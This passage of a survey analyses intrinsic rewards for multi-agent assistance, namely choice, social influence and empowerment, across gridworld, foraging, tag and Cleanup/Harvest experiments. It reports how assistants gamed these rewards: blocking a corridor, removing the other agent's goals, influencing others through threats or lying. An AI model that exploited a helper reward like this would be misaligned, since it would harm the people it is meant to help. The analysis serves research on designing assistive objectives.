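where C(sₜ) is the affected agent's choice in state sₜ and γ_A is the acting agent's discount. The acting agent has no task of its own here. Apart from a small penalty in one game, C is its whole reward, so there is no weight λ to set.

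### Three ways to measure choice

Suppose the affected agent follows the policy π_L, and let Sₜ₊ₙ be the state n steps from now. Discrete choice is the number of states that have any chance of occurring:

DCⁿ(sₜ) = |{ s : P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ, π_L) > 0 }|.

This is easy to interpret, but it gives a path that the agent takes once in a million times the same credit as one it takes every day. It is also hard to compute when there are very many states. Entropic choice uses the probabilities as well:

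ECⁿ(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, π_L) = −Σ P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ, π_L) log P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s | sₜ, π_L).

Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, so entropic choice is a lower bound on the logarithm of discrete choice. For example, if a person at a junction goes straight 90% of the time, left 5% and right 5%, their discrete choice is 3 and their entropic choice is 0.57 bits. If they took all three ways equally often, their discrete choice would still be 3, but their entropic choice would reach its maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

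Immediate choice is a shortcut for entropic choice. It looks only one step ahead and assumes that different actions always lead to different states. The variety of next states is then the same as the variety of next actions, so

IC(sₜ) = H(π_L(· | sₜ)).

The acting agent can calculate immediate choice from the probabilities of the affected agent's next actions, without a model of where those actions lead. But the measure assumes that different actions lead to different states, and it overestimates the affected agent's choice when they don't. If a person chooses equally often among three doors, two of which open into the same room, immediate choice is 1.58 bits, but one-step entropic choice is 0.92 bits.

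*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* remarks that choice depends only on the other agent's states. This fits discrete and entropic choice, but immediate choice depends on the action probabilities, regardless of which states follow.

### Removing the acting agent's own contribution

The state of a shared environment includes both agents' positions, which creates a loophole in entropic choice. If the affected agent is locked in a cell while the acting agent wanders at random among four other cells, the entropy of the joint state is 2 bits, all of it due to the acting agent's wandering. An acting agent that maximised this entropy could earn reward by moving unpredictably while leaving the cell locked.

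Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition on what the acting agent does over the same n steps:

ECⁿ(sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | A_A, π_L, sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ, A_A | π_L, sₜ) − H(A_A | π_L, sₜ),

where A_A is the acting agent's sequence of actions. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about states and actions together, minus the uncertainty about the acting agent's actions. In the example, anyone who knows the acting agent's moves knows where it is, and the prisoner cannot be anywhere else, so the score falls to zero. Immediate choice needs no such correction because it contains only the affected agent's action probabilities.

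The correction also weakens an objection to measures based on reachable states. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that a state can remain reachable even if other agents or outside forces do all the work of getting there, so that the agent's own actions no longer matter. Suppose a robot wheels a patient to one of four rooms, chosen at random, and ignores what the patient asks for. A simple count gives the patient four possible locations. But conditioned on the robot's actions, the patient's location is certain, so entropic choice is zero. The objection still applies when something other than the robot moves the patient.

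### Variety without control

Suppose that a moving floor carries the affected agent to one of four cells, each with probability ¼, whatever that agent does. By definition, its discrete choice is 4 and its entropic choice is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Conditioning on the acting agent's actions doesn't change these values, because the acting agent doesn't cause the movement. The affected agent's empowerment is zero, because all its actions have the same distribution of results.

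The general relation between the two measures follows from the definition of mutual information. If A_L is the affected agent's own sequence of actions, then, with the current state and both policies given,

H(Sₜ₊ₙ | A_A) = I(A_L ; Sₜ₊ₙ | A_A) + H(Sₜ₊ₙ | A_L, A_A).

The left-hand side is entropic choice. On the right, the mutual information is the affected agent's effective empowerment for known moves of the acting agent, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains when both agents' actions are known, which is due to chance alone. In a deterministic world this last term is zero, so entropic choice equals effective empowerment. On the moving floor, the last term accounts for all 2 bits of entropic choice.

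Counting chance outcomes as options can lead the acting agent to harm the agent it is meant to help. Suppose the acting agent can stop the floor, after which the affected agent can step reliably to either of two cells and uses both equally often. Stopping the floor raises the affected agent's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, but lowers its entropic choice from 2 bits to 1 and its discrete choice from 4 to 2. An acting agent rewarded for either kind of choice would leave the floor running. The count of sampled end states that Du and colleagues used in AvE's gridworld has the same flaw, because it also treats chance outcomes as options.

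Immediate choice doesn't show when the affected agent is stuck. If the agent tries five different moves equally often, it scores log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, even though none of the moves has any effect.

### Indifference without options

Another problem comes from Franzmeyer and colleagues' assumption that the affected agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the value it expects from the action and the temperature τ sets how noisy its choices are. It nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest, and picks at random when all actions are equally good.

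This formula implies that an acting agent can raise immediate choice by destroying whatever the affected agent wants, though this is again a deduction, not an observed result. Suppose the affected agent has five moves, and the one that leads towards the only apple in reach is worth 3τ more than each of the others. The agent makes that move 83% of the time and each of the others about 4% of the time, so its immediate choice is 0.98 bits. If the acting agent takes the apple away, all five moves become equally pointless, so the affected agent picks among them at random and its immediate choice rises to 2.32 bits.

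Adding a second, equally good apple in another direction gives 1.40 bits. So the measure rewards the acting agent for adding a worthwhile option, but more for removing every worthwhile option. Discrete choice doesn't have this problem, because a Boltzmann-rational agent gives every action some probability, so the number of states it can reach is the same with or without apples. Entropic choice over several steps still has the problem, because an indifferent agent generally spreads out more than one with a goal.

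Effective empowerment also gives a higher score to random behaviour, as the light switch example showed. The apple example shows how the acting agent can exploit this by removing other agents' reasons to behave non-randomly.

### A door and a dead end

The first experiments used small grids in which each agent can move in four directions or stay still. Before adding an acting agent, Franzmeyer and colleagues mapped the choice available to a single agent that moved at random. All three measures gave similar maps, with high values in open areas and the lowest in a dead-end corridor. Immediate choice was the most local measure, as expected from its one-step horizon.

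They then built two scenarios:

- In the Door scenario, a closed door separates the affected agent from an apple. The door stays open only while the acting agent stands on a switch, which the affected agent cannot operate.
- In the Dead End scenario, the door is always open and the apple lies inside the dead-end corridor. The affected agent needs no help, but the acting agent can get in its way by standing at the entrance.

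While the acting agent moved at random, the affected agent first learned to fetch the apple by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Franzmeyer and colleagues then froze the affected agent's policy and trained the acting agent with choice as its only reward. The acting agent observed both agents' positions, whether the door was open and whether the apple was still there, but nothing marked the apple as the goal. The researchers tried horizons n of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors γ_A of 0.1 and 0.7. A run succeeded if the affected agent got the apple.

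With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the acting agent walked to the switch and stayed there, and the affected agent passed through the door. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, the acting agent did nothing useful and the door stayed shut. The discount factor matters because the acting agent has to walk to the switch before it gets any reward. If the walk takes five steps, for example, a reward at the end is worth 17% of its full value with a discount factor of 0.7, and a thousandth of 1% with a discount factor of 0.1. The horizon matters because a one-step measure doesn't count the space behind the door until the affected agent is right next to it.

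The Dead End scenario produced a more worrying result. When the horizon was short and the discount high, the acting agent stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the affected agent from reaching its apple. It had learned that the affected agent had few choices inside the corridor, so keeping it out earned more reward.

After one step, an agent in the open can be in any of 5 cells, while an agent at the closed end of a corridor one cell wide can be in only 2. The score therefore drops when the affected agent goes into the corridor for an apple. At a discount of 0.1, the present step carries 90% of the total weight, so a future drop hardly matters. At 0.7, the present step carries only 30%, so the acting agent has a reason to prevent the drop.

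A long horizon removes that reason. Within 12 steps, an agent at the end of the corridor can walk back out and reach much of the grid, so being there barely reduces its choice. But blocking the entrance removes the corridor's cells from the count. With the long horizon and the higher discount, the acting agent moved to a distant cell and left the entrance clear. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour.

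This remedy depends on the size of the grid. A horizon of twelve steps is long enough to get out of a short corridor, but it would be too short for a corridor of fifty steps, and the acting agent might again stand guard at the entrance. To set the horizon, a designer would have to know roughly how far the affected agent's plans extend, which is information about its goals.

AvE did not find a horizon that worked in both scenarios:

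| Acting agent's reward | Door: apple reached? | Dead End: path left clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, long horizon, discount 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| AvE, 1 step | No | Yes |
| AvE, 3 steps | Yes | No |
| AvE, 12 steps | No | No |

These grids are deterministic, so choice and empowerment should be closely related here. With a 12-step horizon, opening the door adds reachable cells under either definition, so an assistant that estimated empowerment accurately would probably not leave it shut. AvE's estimate may be inaccurate because, over 12 steps, many end states become so rare that its sample of trajectories includes them one time and misses them the next. That would make the reward noisy, but empowerment could still be the right objective.

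The comparison is also small, with one layout and a yes-or-no result for each scenario, and the choice reward itself failed at some settings. The grids give better evidence about how sensitive these rewards are to the horizon than about which is better.

### Foraging for apples and a game of tag

Entropic choice requires the distribution of states several steps ahead, which takes a lot of computation to find in larger environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore used immediate choice for their remaining experiments. Those experiments do not include AvE, so the paper compares choice with empowerment only in the two small grids.

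The first of these larger environments was level-based foraging, a grid game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair of agents that shared the reward for each apple. They then froze the policy of one, the affected agent, and gave it a new, untrained partner. The partner's reward at each step was the affected agent's immediate choice, with no reward for apples.

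They compared this partner with three others: one that acted at random, one that explored by making the states it visited as varied as possible, and one that received the ordinary reward for apples. They measured how much reward the affected agent collected, averaged over five random seeds (separate training runs with different random starting conditions). The partner trained on immediate choice scored close to the one trained on apples and far above the other two. The exploring partner's poor result indicates that a partner has to seek variety for the other agent rather than for itself.

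The affected agent's immediate choice, the entropy of its next action, rose together with its reward during training, which Franzmeyer and colleagues take as support for the measure. It is not obvious why both rose, because an acting agent that stands beside an apple gives the affected agent one clearly best action, which should lower that entropy. One possible explanation is that collected apples disappear, and the affected agent is less decisive when it has fewer apples to aim for. If so, the acting agent was removing rewards, as in the case above, but in this game it could remove an apple only by helping the affected agent collect it. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from an increase in useful options, but a version in which the acting agent could also destroy apples would.

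The tag game is played in a continuous space. Adversaries chase the affected agent and earn reward for catching it, while the affected agent loses reward when it is caught or leaves the playing area. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained both sides without acting agents, then froze their policies and added three acting agents. Each acting agent's reward was the affected agent's immediate choice, minus a small penalty if the acting agent left the area. The acting agents could observe everyone, but the other players could not observe them.

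Immediate choice suits this game well. An agent with a pursuer close behind has few sensible directions to run, so its next action is predictable. When no pursuer is near, many directions are about equally good, so the entropy is higher. High entropy therefore indicates safety in this game, whereas for the agent that lost its apple it indicated that the agent had nothing left to gain.

The adversaries caught the affected agent less often with helpers trained on immediate choice than in any of the four baselines: no helpers, helpers that moved at random, helpers that received only the penalty for leaving the area, and helpers that shared the affected agent's loss whenever an adversary caught it. The helpers trained on immediate choice learned to protect the agent by getting in the adversaries' way. The comparison with the penalty-only helpers shows that this protection did not come merely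 from keeping three extra bodies inside the playing area.

It is more surprising that helpers rewarded for immediate choice beat those that shared the affected agent's loss, since the latter trained on the outcome that the experiment measured. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that immediate choice was easier to learn from because it gives feedback more often. Catches are rare, and a helper trained on them learns little in between. Immediate choice changes at every step, so a helper can tell straight away whether a move has made the affected agent safer. If so, a supervised reward that also varied with the distance to the nearest adversary might have done as well or better.

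### What the acting agents had access to

The main experiments all train the acting agent alongside agents whose policies are fixed. This makes the results easy to interpret, but it removes much of what makes a multi-agent problem difficult. The adversaries in the tag game never learn to go round the protectors, which they cannot observe. In the Dead End scenario, the affected agent never learns to wait until the entrance is clear or to look for something else to do. A person would adapt, which would change the probabilities used to calculate the acting agent's reward.

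Freezing the policy could also distort immediate choice. A neural network can output nearly equal action probabilities because several actions are equally good, or because the situation never came up in training and the network has no useful estimate of any action. The formula gives both cases the same score, so an acting agent that maximises it may be rewarded for steering the affected agent into unfamiliar situations, where it doesn't know what to do.

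In the foraging and tag experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the reward directly from the affected agent's policy, to keep errors in estimating its action probabilities from affecting the results. The acting agents therefore trained on information that nobody has about a person. In practice, an acting agent would have to estimate those probabilities by watching. Seeing somebody walk through the left-hand door once doesn't reveal whether they would go left 99% of the time or 50%. To tell the difference, the observer would need to see many similar situations, or have a model of the person good enough to predict the probabilities. Such a model would probably contain a good deal of information about what the person wants, which rewarding choice was supposed to make unnecessary.

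## Rewarding an agent for influencing what others do

Like immediate choice, the social influence reward uses the probabilities of another agent's next actions, but it measures how much the acting agent's actions change them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted self-interested agents to learn to coordinate without seeing one another's rewards, and were not trying to protect anyone's options. They expected agents whose actions depend on each other to coordinate better.

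### From a counterfactual to mutual information

Suppose the acting agent k moves first, and the affected agent j sees the move before choosing its own. The calculation has four steps.

1. Agent k takes an action a_k. Given that action and its own view s of the world, j chooses its next action with probabilities p(a_j | a_k, s).
2. The program replaces a_k with an action ã_k that k could have taken, keeps everything else the same, and reads off j's probabilities again.
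3. It repeats this for other alternatives and averages the results, weighting each alternative by the probability that k would have taken it: p(a_j | s) = Σ p(a_j | ã_k, s) p(ã_k | s). This average is what j would do if it ignored k's move.
4. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over all affected agents:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s) ].

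"Everything else" includes j's memory, because two agents that both saw an apple a moment ago may walk towards it without influencing each other. Agent k learns from α times its task reward plus β times c_k, so the ratio β/α has the same role as λ.

To find the average reward in a given situation, multiply each action's divergence by the probability that k takes the action:

Σ p(a_k | s) Σ p(a_j | a_k, s) log [ p(a_j | a_k, s) / p(a_j | s) ].

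The product of the two probabilities in front of the logarithm is the joint probability p(a_k, a_j | s). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a_k | s) gives p(a_k, a_j | s) / [p(a_k | s) p(a_j | s)]. The expression is then the definition of the mutual information I(A_k ; A_j | s), so the acting agent's average reward is the mutual information between its own action and the other agent's action. This is effective empowerment with another agent's behaviour as the outcome.

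For example, say that k has two actions and takes each half the time. After the first, j turns right with probability 0.9, and after the second with probability 0.1. On average j turns right half the time, so either action earns

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The arithmetic is the same as for the unreliable light switch, with j in place of the light, so the result again depends on how often k takes each action. If k takes the first action 90% of the time, its average influence falls to 0.21 bits, and it gets a much larger reward for the rare action than for the common one. If k always takes the first action, its influence is zero, because the average of j's behavior over k's possible actions is then the same as j's behavior after the first action.

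This makes influence a poor reward for steady help. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' Door scenario, the way to help was to walk to the switch and stay on it. An acting agent that was certain to stay there would earn no influence reward for staying, but one that kept stepping on and off could earn some each time the other agent changed course.

### A signal or a threat

In the example, j turns to the right after k's first action, but the calculation doesn't include the reason. Perhaps k's first action is a step towards an apple on the right, and j follows because it has learned that k only moves when there is food. Or perhaps k is aiming a weapon to the left, and j turns right to get out of the way. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases, k earns 0.53 bits either way.

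The signal leaves j with all its options and gives it useful information about them, while the threat attaches a penalty to one of them. A divergence is never negative, so a harmful change cannot reduce the acting agent's influence reward, and an agent trained on influence alone has no reason to prefer the signal. Any preference has to come from the environment, the task reward, or how j learns to respond.

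Jaques and colleagues tested a case in which influence led to help. One agent starts inside a closed box, and the other can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. An ordinary learner opened the box in 0% of runs, while one with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. Its influence reward jumped when it opened the box. But opening the box was the obvious way to affect the trapped agent. If the acting agent could also trap a free agent, doing so would probably change that agent's behaviour just as much, and the acting agent would be rewarded for that too.

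### Apples, a river and a fining beam

The main experiments used two five-agent games in which each apple collected is worth 1 point to the agent that collects it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick too quickly ruin the orchard. Both games are social dilemmas because each agent does better in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all do better if they cooperate. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from its target, so they had a way to threaten each other.

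In the first experiment, the affected agents saw the acting agents' moves before choosing their own. As in Franzmeyer and colleagues' larger games, the program calculated the reward directly from the affected agents' policies. One baseline was a group of ordinary learners trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The other, "visible actions", let agents see what others did but gave no reward for influence. Seeing others' actions helped, and the influence reward eventually raised the group's total further in both games.

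Jaques and colleagues then watched some of the successful agents. In one Cleanup run, only the purple agent had the influence reward. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples, but the purple one moved only when it was going after an apple. A yellow agent nearby could therefore infer from the purple agent's movement that there was an apple outside its own view, and it changed its plans accordingly. In another case, an agent cleaning the river could tell from the purple agent's turn away from the orchard that no apples had grown yet.

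The purple agent gave the others information about which of their options was worth taking. It did not give them any new places to go, since the yellow agent could have walked to the apple without the hint. Most of the option-based rewards do not measure this kind of information.

The table gives the group's final totals, including those for the two versions of the reward described below. Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ too much and requires them to see one another's rewards.

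| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C without influence | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat A3C in both games. The first two beat inequity aversion only in Harvest, and the third beats it only in Cleanup.

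Each result comes from the best setting of hyperparameters (values fixed before training, such as the learning rate) that a random search found, run with five random seeds. The influence agents had more hyperparameters to search over than the baselines did, including the weight β and the number of acting agents, which gave them more chances of a lucky setting. To check for this, Jaques and colleagues also plotted the five best settings for each method, and the influence agents still did better.

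The best runs of the first experiment used variants of the reward derived above, since the search also covered other ways of comparing the two sets of probabilities. The best Cleanup runs used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the divergence in the formula, and the best Harvest runs used the log ratio for the single pair of actions that occurred. The best Cleanup setting also rewarded the affected agents for being open to influence, so its total of 190 is the result of two incentives. If the affected agent were a person, any incentive to be open to influence would have to come from their own goals.

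In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues left out seeds in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because those groups scored very well. With one fewer picker, the orchard lasted longer. The influence reward may therefore help partly by distracting agents from picking. A control group given an unrelated bonus would show how much of the gain comes from influence in particular.

### Messages that the listener can ignore

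The second experiment gave every agent a channel for messages. At each step an agent sends one symbol from a small set (nine symbols in the best Cleanup setting, seven in Harvest), and all the others receive it at the next step. Each agent has two policies. One controls its movements and learns only from the task reward. The other picks the symbols and learns from the task reward plus an influence reward in which the previous message m_k takes the place of the action:

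c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | m_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s) ].

In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no task reward. Agents rewarded for influence learned faster than agents whose message policy learned from the task reward alone, and they scored higher for most of training. They also used symbols more consistently, with a given symbol tending to accompany a particular action by the sender.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another's actions in an uncooperative way, but they argue that influence through messages must be useful to the listener. The listener can ignore a message, and its movements are trained only on the task reward, so it will change its actions only if the message helps it earn more reward.

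As evidence, they measured the correlation between how much an agent was influenced and how much task reward it earned, over 100 combinations of hyperparameters and seeds. It was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest (p < 0.001 for both). But runs where learning went badly would have produced little reward and little influence, which could cause such a correlation even if the messages were useless. A more direct test would be to scramble the messages sent to trained listeners and measure how much reward the listeners lose.

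Influence also exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as listeners paying attention only when it benefits them, but the pattern could also come from the speaker. In the earlier example where k takes one action 90% of the time, k's influence is above average in exactly the other 10% of steps, even though j responds to every action in the same way.

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Suppose two apples are equally close to the listener, one on its left and one on its right. The listener loses nothing by using the speaker's symbol to choose between them, so the speaker can earn up to 1 bit for a message that gains the listener nothing. Training on the task reward discourages a listener from following messages that make it lose points, but doesn't ensure that the messages it follows help it.

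Listeners can also learn to respond to threats. If one symbol regularly comes just before a shot from the fining beam, a listener that runs when it receives the symbol avoids losing 50 points. The listener does better by obeying the symbol than by ignoring it, as the argument requires, but it would do better still if the speaker weren't there. The experiment made such threats less likely by training movement and shooting on the task reward alone, so an agent had no reason to shoot just to make its messages more influential. It might still learn to shoot if driving others away left it more apples.

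Jaques and colleagues note that lying may not reduce a speaker's influence in one-shot encounters. Their agents meet repeatedly, so listeners learn to disregard a speaker that lies. A speaker that meets each listener only once has nothing to lose by misleading it, particularly if the listener has learned from more honest speakers what the symbols usually mean. The argument that lying reduces influence therefore depends on the listener having time to learn from this particular speaker, and on the speaker still being around when it has.

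### A learned model of the other agents

The third experiment removed the need to look inside another agent's policy. Each agent trains a neural network to predict what the others will do next, from their previous actions and its own view of the game. It then asks this network how the predictions would change if it had acted differently:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p̂(a_j at t+1 | a_k at t, s_k) ‖ p̂(a_j at t+1 | s_k) ],

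where p̂ is the network's prediction and s_k is the acting agent's view. Influence now takes one step to arrive, so nobody has to move first and every agent can influence every other.

An agent earns this reward only for influencing agents it can see, because its predictions about the others are less reliable. Jaques and colleagues note that this may encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also like company. But this tendency would be a nuisance in a robot sharing a narrow corridor with someone.

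The baseline had the same prediction network but no influence reward. Learning to predict others raised the group's total reward, and rewarding influence raised it further. This version is the closest to what an assistant could use with people, since it requires only watching what they do. Unlike the first version, however, it has the weakness that the agent earns reward for the influence it predicts, whether or not that influence is real. If the network wrongly predicts that people respond to some gesture, the agent will be rewarded for making it until further training corrects the prediction.

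### Other attempts in Cleanup and Harvest

An independent comparison by Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, found a much smaller benefit. They trained groups of five agents in both games with several kinds of extra reward, and searched for good hyperparameters for each. All five agents in the influence group earned the influence reward, using learned models of the agents they could see. In Cleanup, this group did only slightly better than ordinary learners, and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, given for reaching situations they failed to predict. Agents that took account of one another's rewards did best. In Harvest, most methods scored about the same.

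These agents trained for at most a million steps, far fewer than the original ones. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) reports that the first version scored 200 in Cleanup after 300 million steps, while inequity aversion scored about 250 after 160 million. So Xiang and colleagues do not show that influence fails when agents train for long enough. Their curiosity results are more informative, because curiosity is the sort of unrelated bonus that the original experiments lacked, and it worked equally well.

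*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment in the same two games. It found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the outcome with PPO, a newer training method that Xiang and colleagues also used. The thesis did not tune the hyperparameters, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without the extra rewards, so the result is weak evidence either way.

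### Influence on where another agent ends up

A closed door affects people differently from a message. If a person tries to walk through it, the door changes the result of their action, and it changes their choice of action only once they have learned that trying is pointless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, therefore measure influence on the other agent's next state. Their reward for agent 1, called EITI, is

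log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ],

where s₂′ is agent 2's next state. The top of the fraction takes agent 1's state and action into account, and the bottom averages over them. Agent 2's own action a₂ appears in both, so the reward measures what agent 1 contributes beyond agent 2's own choice. Its average is again a mutual information.

A second reward, EDTI, also considers what the next state is worth to agent 2:

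u₂ + γ [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ] V₂(s′).

Here u₂ is agent 2's own curiosity reward, γ is the discount factor, and V₂ is the reward agent 2 can expect from then on.

A door that opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch illustrates the difference. Suppose agent 1 is on the switch half the times that agent 2 tries to get through. If agent 1 is on it and agent 2 passes, EITI is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If agent 1 is off it and the closed door blocks agent 2, EITI is also 1 bit, so it rewards helping and obstructing equally. Now suppose agent 2 can expect 100 points on the far side of the door and 10 on the near side. Ignoring discounting and curiosity, EDTI rewards agent 1 with 50 points for letting agent 2 through and 5 for shutting it out.

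EDTI can therefore distinguish helpful from harmful influence, but only because it uses information about what agent 2 values. That information was available in these experiments because the agents shared a task reward and could use one another's value estimates during training.

Wang and colleagues tested both rewards on team tasks where the task reward is rare, with five seeds each. In the first task, two agents must both get through a door that opens when one of them stands on a switch. EITI and EDTI agents learned to do this, while agents with the social influence reward plus curiosity did not in the same time. This is probably because the door affects where agent 2's steps take it from the start, but affects which way agent 2 chooses to walk only after it has discovered the use of an open door.

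The second task has three doors to three rooms, only one of which contains a reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, EITI agents still treated all the doors alike, while EDTI agents had picked out the useful one and did better. In a third task, two agents have to push a heavy box together. Both new rewards led to success, while the baselines earned almost nothing. EITI did better than EDTI where every interaction led towards the task reward, because EDTI takes time to learn what the next states are worth.

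*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) also combines influence with curiosity, by having agents reward their peers for influencing them to discover new states. Like the EDTI reward, this favors influence toward a particular end, in this case novelty, which the affected agent may or may not want.

It is also possible to reward an agent for being somewhere it could have influence, whatever it then does. The method SCIC comes from Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind AvE. Agent i's reward for agent j is

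I(S_j at t+1 ; A_i at t | S_i = s),

calculated as if i picked its action at random, with all actions equally likely. This is close to transfer empowerment, which also measures the effect of one agent's actions on another's later state. Because the formula ignores i's actual habits, an agent that stays on the switch permanently still earns the reward, as it could step off. The same is true of an agent that stands in a doorway permanently.

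SCIC was tested on three kinds of team task, in which three to five agents chased prey, spread out over landmarks or formed a line. It beat the social influence reward on all of them, though its lead over the other methods was small with four hunters, and it only tied with one of them when three agents formed a line. Calculating influence from the actions the agents took, instead of random ones, worsened the results. In the chase with five hunters, the best of the weights tried was 0.01, and larger weights did worse.

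### Coordination without influence

Two agents' actions can have mutual information without either agent influencing the other. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original reward has a problem when two agents act at the same moment and each looks only at the current state. Their actions are then independent given that state, so the mutual information is always zero. Jaques and colleagues avoid this by having one agent act first or by measuring the effect one step later. A one-step delay may be too long for a pack of wolves that has to close in on its prey all at once.

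Kim and colleagues instead give all the agents the same random number z at every step, and each agent chooses its action based on the state and z. If z works like a coin and two agents both go left on heads and right on tails, their actions share 1 bit of information, although changing one agent's action would have no effect on the other's. The counterfactual calculation excludes common causes like z by holding everything else fixed.

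To calculate the reward, they use the same kind of lower bound as Mohamed and Rezende did for empowerment, with a network q that guesses one agent's action from the other's:

I(A_i ; A_j | s) ≥ H(A_j | s) + E[ log q(A_j | A_i, s) ].

The first term encourages agents to vary their actions, and the second encourages them to vary them in ways their teammates could predict. In a chase where catching each prey took two hunters, four agents with this reward set out in pairs early in training, while four agents rewarded only for variety went off separately.

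The resulting method, VM3-AC, outperformed the social influence reward on four kinds of team task, averaged over seven seeds. Its lead was largest where agents had to act simultaneously. Agents trained with the social influence reward still did better than agents with no such reward.

After training, Kim and colleagues replaced the random z with a constant, which made the agents' actions independent again. Scores in the chase hardly changed: 413 with the random z and 409 without it for two agents, 734 and 743 for three, and 1,123 and 1,147 for four. The mutual information had helped the agents learn to work together well, but by then they no longer needed it.

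## Empowerment among several agents at once

Most of the methods so far reward one agent based on a measurement of another. When several agents act on one another, each agent's actions also disturb the results of the others' actions. Suppose Ann and Ben share a lamp, and each has a button that switches it between on and off. If Ben never presses his button, Ann decides whether the lamp ends up on, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ben presses at random one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, the same as with the unreliable light switch. If he presses at random half the time, it falls to zero, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever she does.

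Ben's control over the lamp adds noise to Ann's only because she doesn't know what he will do. If she could see his choice before making her own, she would regain the full bit of empowerment.

### Whose actions and whose states

The mutual information can take its actions from one agent and its states from another, which gives four quantities.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose later states |
|---|---|---|
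| Own empowerment | The acting agent's | The acting agent's |
| Other-agent empowerment | The affected agent's | The affected agent's |
| Transfer empowerment | One agent's | Another agent's (in some papers, its later actions) |
| Joint empowerment | All the agents' together | The state of the whole environment |

AvE adds other-agent empowerment to an assistant's reward. Transfer empowerment runs from one agent to the other, and reversing its direction changes which agent has control.

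Joint empowerment treats the group as a single agent. It is at least as large as any one member's empowerment, but it doesn't depend on which member has control. Ann and Ben have 1 bit of joint empowerment over the lamp, and they would still have 1 bit if Ben disconnected Ann's button.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that if a human and a robot could both sense the whole environment, the human's own empowerment would equal the transfer empowerment from human to robot. A designer who wants to weight the two separately has to decide which parts of the world count as the human's state and which as the robot's.

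### A game companion

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, combined three of these quantities to control a companion in a simple dungeon game. (An NPC, or non-player character, is one that the computer controls.) The player, the companion and any enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. At each turn the companion takes the action that maximises

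α_C · E[𝔈_C] + α_P · E[𝔈_P] + α_T · E[𝔈_T],

where E averages over what the others might do next. 𝔈_C is the companion's own empowerment, 𝔈_P is the player's, and 𝔈_T is transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. The weights were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the companion looked two of its own turns ahead. It knew the rules of the game, so it planned its moves without any training.

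Each term had a visible effect. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion shot the enemy as long as α_P was above zero, whatever the other two weights were, because a dead player has no empowerment. When the player walked through a narrow corridor, the companion's own empowerment favored staying behind, since a corridor leaves little room to move. The transfer term outweighed this once α_T reached 0.3, and the companion followed. The player's empowerment also led the companion to stand diagonally from the player, where it blocked none of the player's four moves.

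Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected two failures of the plain formula. Characters in such games usually fight equally well until they die, so an injury has no effect on empowerment unless death is near enough for the companion to foresee. With a two-turn lookahead, the companion ignored attacks on a player with more than two health points. The researchers therefore made actions fail more often as health falls. At half health, an action works half the time and otherwise has the same result as waiting. A choice between waiting and taking one step is then worth 0.32 bits instead of 1, so the companion has a reason to prevent injuries as well as deaths.

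The other failure was that the companion sometimes avoided the player, because it assumed the player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting the companion. The researchers added a "trust" rule that leaves out any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero in one step.

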